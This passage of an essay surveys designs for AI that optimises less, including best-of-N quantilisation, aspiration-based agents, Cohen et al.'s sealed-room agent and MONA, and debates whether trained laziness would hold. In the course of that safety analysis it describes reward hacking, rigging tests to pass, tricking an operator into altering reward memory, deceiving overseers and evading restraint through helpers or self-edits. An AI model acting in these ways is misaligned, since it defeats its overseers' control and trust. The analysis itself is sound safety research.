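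Something close to a quantiliser is easy to build from a language model. The model writes 100 answers, another program scores them, and the system uses the one with the highest score. No answer is more than 100 times as likely as it would be in a single attempt. Most of the recent evidence is about this method, known as best-of-N. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) explains that best-of-N encourages reward hacking when the scores are accurate only for typical answers, because the top answer may be an unusual one that the scorer overrates. Its remedy is to lower the scores of unusual answers, which, like Taylor's design, keeps the system near its ordinary behaviour.

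*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested a softer version on models that control robots. The system chose at random from 75 scored candidates, favouring those with higher scores, instead of always taking the highest. Without any selection, the robots completed 43.8% of tasks safely. The better settings raised this by about 8 or 9 percentage points, but most of the gain disappeared when the choice was too random. No setting was best for every kind of scoring error, and the paper calls the method a "modest mitigation".

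*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, says weaker optimisation would probably be a poor trade-off, because it holds an AI back on harmless tasks as well as dangerous ones. In practice, choosing among a model's finished answers applies quantilisation to its output, but doesn't make the model itself reason like a quantiliser. A researcher who co-wrote Forethought's work on risk-averse AI called training a quantiliser an open problem in an online reply to a reader.

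### Aiming for a target

Aspiration-based agents limit how much the AI tries to achieve. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) describes one such design. Co-author Jobst Heitzig, of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, leads a project on agents of this kind. A user gives the agent a range of acceptable results covering several measures. For example, the user might want exactly ten pieces of fruit, in any mixture of apples and oranges, for no more than a euro each, in which case eleven pieces would be as wrong as nine.

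The agent uses a model of its surroundings to work out which average results it can reach from each situation. It picks a few possible actions, gives each its own smaller target, and chooses among them with probabilities that make the overall average meet its current target. After acting, it sets a new target for its new situation and repeats the process. Dima and colleagues prove that if the original target is achievable and the model is accurate, the average result will be acceptable.

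Many plans can hit a target, so an agent that aims for one can choose the more cautious plans, whereas a maximiser often has only one best plan. The calculation is also manageable, because the work grows only in proportion to the number of possible transitions between situations. But the method needs a complete list of those situations, which we don't have for the real world.

The guarantee applies only to the average, so it has the same weakness as Armstrong's agent, which built a huge factory and used a lottery to decide whether to switch it on. An AI asked to restore the Earth's average temperature could toss a coin to choose between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect. The cautious preferences have to rule this out, and they are hard to get right. A rule meant to prevent extreme effort can merely postpone it. Suppose an agent has a week to pick 14 apples and can pick at most six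 a day. Two a day would be enough, but if its rule is to do as little as possible each day while keeping the target within reach, it will idle for four days, pick two apples on the fifth, and then have to pick six on each of the last two.

The target also has to be within reach. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) simulated a learner that rates each action by multiplying how often it has tried the action by how far the results exceed or fall short of a satisfactory level. Suppose it has tried one action 60% of the time and another 10%. If both exceed the level by two points, they rate 1.2 and 0.2, so the learner stays with the familiar one. If both fall short by two points, they rate −1.2 and −0.2, so it switches to the less familiar one. If no action can reach the level, the learner never settles on one. The simulations were not about safety, but an AI with an unreachable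 target might also never settle. Pihlakas and Kuriakose's models in *BioBlue* sometimes overshot even when the target was easy to reach.

### Working only until the door opens

The remaining design isn't lazy. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) describes an agent that maximises its reward as hard as it can, but only within one episode. The agent runs on a computer in a sealed room, where a human operator reads its messages and gives it rewards. When the operator opens the door to leave, the episode ends and any remaining rewards are zero.

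The agent can't affect the outside world until the door opens, and by then its rewards are settled, so taking over the world would gain it nothing. Cohen and colleagues call such an agent "unambitious". It asks a human mentor for help less and less often, and they prove that it will eventually earn at least as much reward as the mentor.

The agent also has to learn from experience that outside events don't matter. It might instead suspect that its reward is whatever number the computer's memory holds, and that it could trick the operator into having someone alter the memory later. To discourage such theories, Cohen and colleagues penalise explanations of the world that need a lot of memory during an episode. They prove that if the penalty is severe enough, the agent will very probably end up with harmless beliefs.

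This proof assumes that keeping track of the outside world takes more memory than keeping track of the room alone. Cohen and colleagues' evidence comes from ten simple simulated tasks, where successful programs generally used larger networks when the task was more complicated. A task with two variables needed a layer of 20 units, and two tasks with 24 variables needed 400 and 1,600. They say this doesn't settle the matter. The agent also can't be built as described, because it would have to simulate the entire world many times over. And it could still deceive the operator with a convincing but wrong answer, which might do harm once someone acted on it outside the room.

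Companies that sell AI agents mostly want them to work outside sealed rooms, but short-sightedness may still be useful there. *MONA* (2025) proposes training agents to look only a short way ahead. Each step is rewarded for its immediate result and for whether an overseer approves of it, but not for what it leads to later. Suppose an agent writes tests for a program, then writes the program and earns a reward if it passes. Ordinary training encourages the agent to write easy tests. Under *MONA*'s method, the later reward doesn't affect how the agent learns to write tests, so the agent gains nothing by making them easy. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* reports that this can prevent reward hacking spread over several steps, and describes it as more promising than making an AI optimise less. The method is limited by how well the overseer can recognise a bad step before seeing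 what it leads to.

### Would trained laziness be a surface patch?

Developers mostly shape today's systems by training rather than by writing their decision rules by hand. On the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a huge international effort to train an AI to be lazy. Its practice problems would penalise the AI for doing more or trying harder than a problem required, and for persisting when a problem took too much effort. They predict that even this would produce only a "surface patch". The AI might be genuinely lazy in situations like the practice problems, but laziness would not be part of the planning it relied on once developers had pushed it until it could cure cancer.

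On this view, "push" is simpler than "push a little". To push, a planner needs only a direction and a way to tell which actions move the world furthest in that direction. To push a little, it also needs to know how much is enough, what counts as pushing, and when to stop checking that it has pushed the right amount. Training has to get all three right, and any of them could fail when the AI changes itself.

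The designs above give this some support, since nearly all of them need an extra part that is hard to specify, such as a base distribution, a measure of impact or a definition of caution. Another reason to take it seriously is that difficult work requires persistence. An AI that cures cancer will probably have kept going through thousands of failed ideas, and training that rewards such persistence would work against training the AI to be lazy.

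On the other hand, "push a little" could be simpler than Yudkowsky and Soares suggest. In the expected value of control, laziness is a single term that subtracts effort from the value of an action. An agent that plans this way needs no separate rule for when to stop checking, because it stops when another check isn't worth the effort. The difficulty returns if the agent can use helpers, whose effort has to count too, or take actions that need little effort but do great harm. Training also favours whatever earns rewards, not simply the simplest structure, and an aversion to wasted computation might earn them on almost every task. People are a partial counterexample, since they can be clever enough to cure diseases and still dislike effort, although they can't rewrite their own brains.

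Some of the designers would answer that they don't rely on trained laziness. Dima and colleagues' agent calculates its actions with an explicit procedure, so training doesn't have to instil its moderation. Cohen and colleagues' agent needs no moderation, because the goal it pursues as hard as it can covers nothing beyond the door. These replies hold only if someone can build a capable AI in one of these ways, and the most capable systems so far have come from training. But if Yudkowsky and Soares are right to doubt that training can reliably instil any goal, trained honesty would be as fragile as trained laziness.

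Researchers could test part of the prediction by training a model to stop when its results are good enough on one set of tasks, then training it to solve much harder problems of another kind and checking whether it still stops. They could also let it start a helper without the same training, or edit its own instructions, and see whether it uses either to get around its restraint. It would count against the surface-patch view if the laziness survived all these tests and survived better in more capable models, while it would support that view if the laziness disappeared as soon as the problems became hard.

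No such test could settle whether the prediction is right, because it is about superintelligence. A habit can hold at every level of ability researchers have tried and fail at the next. But even a superficial habit can prevent accidents in weaker systems, as long as they stay in the kinds of situation it was trained for. OpenAI is currently trying to teach its models to stop when a task is impossible. This might work well enough for the models it has now, but that would be a poor reason to trust their successors.
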